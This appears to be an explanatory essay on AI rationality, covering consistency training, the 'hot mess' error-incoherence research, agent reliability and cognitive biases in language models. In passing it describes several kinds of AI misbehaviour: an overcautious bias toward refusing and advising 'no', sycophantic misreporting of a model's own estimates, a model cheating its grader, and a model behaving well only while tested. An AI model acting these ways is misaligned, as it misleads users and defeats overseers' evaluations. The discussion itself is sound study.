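Some researchers train models directly for consistency, so that a model behaves the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. Jhaveri and colleagues cite Chua and colleagues (2024) and Irpan and colleagues (2025) as examples. Researchers can apply this training to a model's answers or to its internal activity.

To train the wedding adviser this way, the developer could ask for the chance of rain in a neutral prompt and record the answer, say 50%. The developer would then add "we're sure it'll be dry!" to the prompt and reward the adviser for still answering 50%. After many such examples, the couple's enthusiasm should affect the forecast less, even when it's worded in ways the adviser hasn't seen.

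Consistency training supports belief coherence, but it doesn't make the answers true. If the evidence supports 30%, the adviser will learn to say 50% to everyone. Jhaveri and colleagues note that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones. The developer must also decide which cues are irrelevant. "The sky has just gone black" is evidence about the weather, while "We're sure it'll be dry" is not, and an adviser that learnt to ignore everything users say would be worse at revising its credences. Rewards for calibrated confidence avoid this problem because they compare the stated probability with what happens.

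### Pleasing the user

Commercial pressure can also make models less rational. Many developers train models partly on ratings from people, who like to hear that they are right. This can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that human raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

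Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, so that the garden is worth 50 on average and the hall 60. The couple have dreamed of a garden wedding, so if they rate the advice as soon as they get it, they might approve of it 90% of the time when it favours the garden and 60% when it favours the hall. Training on these ratings teaches the adviser to recommend the garden. If they rated the advice after the wedding, by how well the day went, the hall would earn the higher rating on average. People reward accuracy more reliably when they know the outcome, or when a computer can check the answer.

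A sycophantic adviser might tell a hopeful couple that the chance of rain on their wedding day is 20%, and tell the groom's anxious mother that it is 60%. These estimates are inconsistent, and at least one is badly wrong, but giving them is effective if the adviser's goal is approval. The adviser may still have a well-calibrated estimate internally, since it has learnt only to state a different one. Training on ratings can therefore make a system better at pursuing one goal while making its stated beliefs less consistent and less accurate.

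Developers have a reason to reduce flattery, since flattery that leads to a ruined wedding, a failed program or a wrong diagnosis will eventually drive customers away. Consistency training is well suited to removing the effect of a user's opinion on the model's answers. This commercial incentive is strong when mistakes come to light quickly but weak when users never learn the truth, as with advice about a distant future or praise for a mediocre poem. In those cases, the reward for pleasing the user may well outweigh that incentive.

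## Whether more capable models behave more consistently

If training and competition push AI towards rationality, more capable systems should already behave more consistently than weaker ones. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, suggested the opposite in his "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, and that it should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He also observed that when language models misbehave, they almost always do something ill-judged rather than pursue some other clear goal, and that a small change in the prompt or the random sampling might have led them to do something else.

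### The survey behind the hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

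This is weak evidence, and he called it a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence. They may also have judged clever animals incoherent only because they understood those animals less well. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can explain fewer of its actions.

The instructions also conflated several ideas. They asked both how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 essay about later research on the theory, points out that a thermostat does well on the first question because its goal is simple. A company with hundreds of goals does badly on that question even if none of them conflict.

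A less coherent agent can still be more effective if its raw capability is high enough. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. An agent with a raw capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a raw capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on an online forum, gives the example of the United States Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organisations in the survey but would probably still gather resources and power effectively if it could achieve almost anything it wanted. A commenter on the reply adds that people often sabotage themselves but still decide what happens to gorillas.

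### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. The result is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation between attempts.

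The measure is easiest to understand for programming tasks, where a computer runs tests on the model's code. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.6. The average squared error is 0.4, made up of bias² of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.24 / 0.4 = 60%, the same as the pass rate, and this holds for any pass rate above zero and below 100%. Over many equally weighted tests, if we pick one of the model's failures at random, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt at the same test would pass. Users can use it to judge whether trying again is worthwhile.

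But a high figure doesn't mean the model is erratic. A model that passes a single test 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99%, while one that never passes has 0%. In the Brier-score version for multiple-choice questions, blind guessing among four options gives only 50%.

The ratio can also rise while a model becomes steadier. Suppose that a new model reduces bias² from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08:

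| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| New model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The new model has a quarter of the old model's error and varies less between attempts, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Judging whether models are becoming more consistent therefore requires the variance itself as well as the ratio.

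### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025 and mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included:

- multiple-choice exams, namely MMLU and the harder science exam GPQA
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model feels about being disconnected

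They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the exams, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so some of the variation came from the examples rather than random sampling. They let the frontier models state a probability for every option, so a model could express uncertainty instead of guessing.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model wrote more reasoning on average or took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence and the rate at which it rose with reasoning length were nearly the same at every size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

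Questions that prompt long reasoning also tend to be hard, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they split each model's attempts at its median reasoning length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no increase on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

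Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, so error-incoherence rose, as in the table. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

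Two techniques reduced error-incoherence. Setting a larger reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons, made the models more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. The other technique was ensembling, or averaging several independent answers. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the new model in the table averaged four answers, its variance would fall from 0.08 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. With 16 answers, error-incoherence would be 20%. Averaging works for exam questions and forecasts, but an agent can't average several attempts once it has deleted a file or cancelled a hall.

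Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on 2026 models. Sonnet 4 and o4-mini are now far less capable than the best models, so the exact figures may well be out of date.

### A technical term with an ordinary name

*The Hot Mess of AI* at first called its measure "incoherence", and its conference abstract still does. In the essay about the paper, RobertM, a LessWrong user, objects that readers will take the word in its ordinary sense. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever makes a mistake, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because nearly all its error comes from variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

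In replies to the essay, the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely, that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, and that they had written an accompanying blog post too hastily. They revised the post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". They stood by the paper, arguing that developers work hard to reduce a model's errors but do little to influence how those errors divide into bias and variance.

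RobertM also complains that the abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. The researchers answered that error-incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of their three settings. But those two settings, the 2023 survey and the tiny networks, tell us the least about large language models. The blog post now describes the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right to me.

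The main finding, that these models' mistakes were more scattered on harder questions, is informative. Another commenter considers it trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are naturally random. I don't find this convincing, because people often make consistent mistakes on hard questions, for instance when they all believe the same myth. And if a model failed harder tests more often and nothing else changed, its error-incoherence would fall, because a test it never passes contributes only bias.

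### What the results can't distinguish

Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. Long arguments may be able to support several plausible answers to a question when short ones can support only one, in which case longer attempts would scatter more whichever model wrote them. A model may also write more on the attempts where it happens to be unsure. The comparison of reasoning budgets is closer to an experiment because the researchers set the budgets themselves, and larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. I suspect long reasoning is more often a symptom of uncertainty than a cause of inconsistency.

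Error-incoherence also combines failures with different causes. Suppose a couple mention early in a long conversation that the bride's grandmother uses a wheelchair, and in some runs the adviser later recommends a garden with steps. The adviser may have lost track of the wheelchair, and repeating that detail just before the decision should help. It may never have checked whether the garden has steps, and then prompting it to look for missing information would help more. Or it may have considered both facts and given too little weight to the grandmother's comfort. All three failures would add to the variance if they happened in only some runs, but only the last concerns what the adviser values.

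Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They take their results as evidence that failures will be erratic, and they compare such failures to industrial accidents. Their revised blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They acknowledge that their method works only where there is a well-defined right answer, and that it can't reliably measure hidden goals. RobertM raises the case of a model that behaves well while researchers are testing it and pursues its own goal later. The researchers reply that such a model would show up as bias, but this is true only if the tests include situations in which it acts on that goal.

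They also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developer wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, but worry that it would become the main source of bias wherever developers specify the objective badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests may be an example. A model that always exploits the grader is very consistent, and making it more capable would not by itself remove that error.

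### Reliability over two years of releases

A broader study, though not a replication, supports the view that greater capability doesn't automatically bring much more consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of agent tasks. They measured consistency between runs, how well models handled changes such as reworded instructions or renamed tool settings, and how well a model's stated confidence predicted its success. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. The researchers say consistency and predictable failure are the areas that most need research.

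Their measure of consistent outcomes can also fall when a model improves. If a model succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. As models learn to do harder tasks, they will go through a stage on many of them where they succeed only some of the time. We would therefore expect some lack of improvement in consistency while capability is growing, even if models eventually become reliable at each task.

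The inconsistency can still harm people who rely on agents today, before the tasks become reliable. Rabanser and colleagues also count differences between runs in cost and in the order of actions as inconsistency. An auditor may need an agent to take the same steps each time, but a writer who asks for ten opening lines wants them to differ. In games such as poker, varying moves at random can even be the best strategy.

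### Human biases in language models

A model that makes the same mistake every time has an error-incoherence of zero, so detecting such mistakes requires a different sort of test. Psychologists have many tests for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from some standard of good reasoning, such as the laws of probability.

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a series of classic psychology experiments. It did about as well as people or better on many of the written problems, and it beat people at a gambling game in which players learn which option pays best. But in the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, it made the same mistake as most people, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. Small changes to the wording of problems could also make its answers much worse, and it reasoned very poorly about causes.

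In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that one kind of bias first grew with capability and then nearly vanished. They used new versions of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, a cake and a candle cost 110 together, and the cake costs 100 more than the candle. Many people say the candle costs 10, but it costs 5. The smallest models mostly failed to understand such puzzles. Larger ones understood them well enough to give the tempting answer, as people do. The ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, usually got them right.

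So a bias can appear when a model becomes capable enough to make a human mistake, then disappear as it becomes more capable still. A researcher who compared only the small and medium-sized models would have concluded that scale makes models less rational.

In a 2024 study, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven language models a set of classic problems and found that most wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Instead, the models often made calculation errors or illogical arguments, and the same model could answer the same question differently on different attempts.

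### Which biases shrink with capability

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison between models and people. It tests models with questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from psychology, economics and other fields, and compares their scores with human results from earlier studies. The models it tested are now old. The strongest included GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, and the weaker ones were from the generation of Llama 2.

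The stronger models were much less prone than people to most of the biases in decision-making that the benchmark covers. The tests in this group include:

- the framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same choice lead to different decisions
- the conjunction fallacy
- confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports what one already thinks
- the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind

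Stronger models also did better than people on puzzles like the one about the cake, and nearly all the models except the smallest were less influenced by the prospect of regret. The strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's more recent study showed little sign of framing effects.

Some of this improvement may come from memory. The classic puzzles appear all over the internet, along with explanations of why people get them wrong, so a model can recognise a puzzle and repeat the explanation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Hagendorff and colleagues reduce it by using new puzzles, but these puzzles still have a familiar structure.

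### Which biases persist

GPT-4o and DeepSeek still had trouble with belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. The stronger models were also no better than people at one form of base-rate neglect, in which one vivid story outweighs statistics. An adviser with this bias might reject a hall with two hundred good reviews because one guest had a terrible evening.

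Two other apparent biases in the stronger models may not be errors. These models showed the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate oneself above others, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In people these are errors on the whole, because most people can't be much better than the typical person. But if a model is less biased than people on most tests, its rating of itself as less biased is accurate. Researchers have to compare a model's self-assessment with its own results to tell whether it is accurate.

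The benchmark's results on games depend heavily on what it counts as rational. Most models scored below the human average of 0.72, and the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as the rational choice in a single round. In another part of the benchmark, where the game continues indefinitely, players score highly for cooperating, and nearly all the models beat people at these games of cooperation and coordination. A model trained to be considerate might cooperate in both. If it cared about what the other player received, it would lose points in the single round without having reasoned badly.

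The trend may also differ between beliefs and preferences. In a working paper, Pietro Bini and colleagues report that larger and more advanced models often give rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how to revise a probability. Their answers to questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, become more like people's as the models grow larger and more advanced. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' valuations of lotteries moved closer to expected utility as capability increased, so the evidence on preferences is mixed. The two studies used different questions, and a human-like answer about a gamble may reflect a dislike of risk that people would call reasonable.

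### Biases stronger than in people

In at least one area, language models have been more biased than people. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with human volunteers on moral dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, and the models showed this bias even more strongly. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. An adviser with this habit would answer "no" if a couple asked whether to move their wedding indoors, and also if they asked whether to keep it in the garden.

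Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without the training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. That is plausible, because a developer who wants a cautious assistant may reward it for refusing and for advising against action, much as human ratings can reward sycophancy. Greater capability alone won't necessarily remove such habits, since a more capable model can also learn more precisely what its raters reward. Biases have shrunk most on problems with a correct answer that a developer can check.
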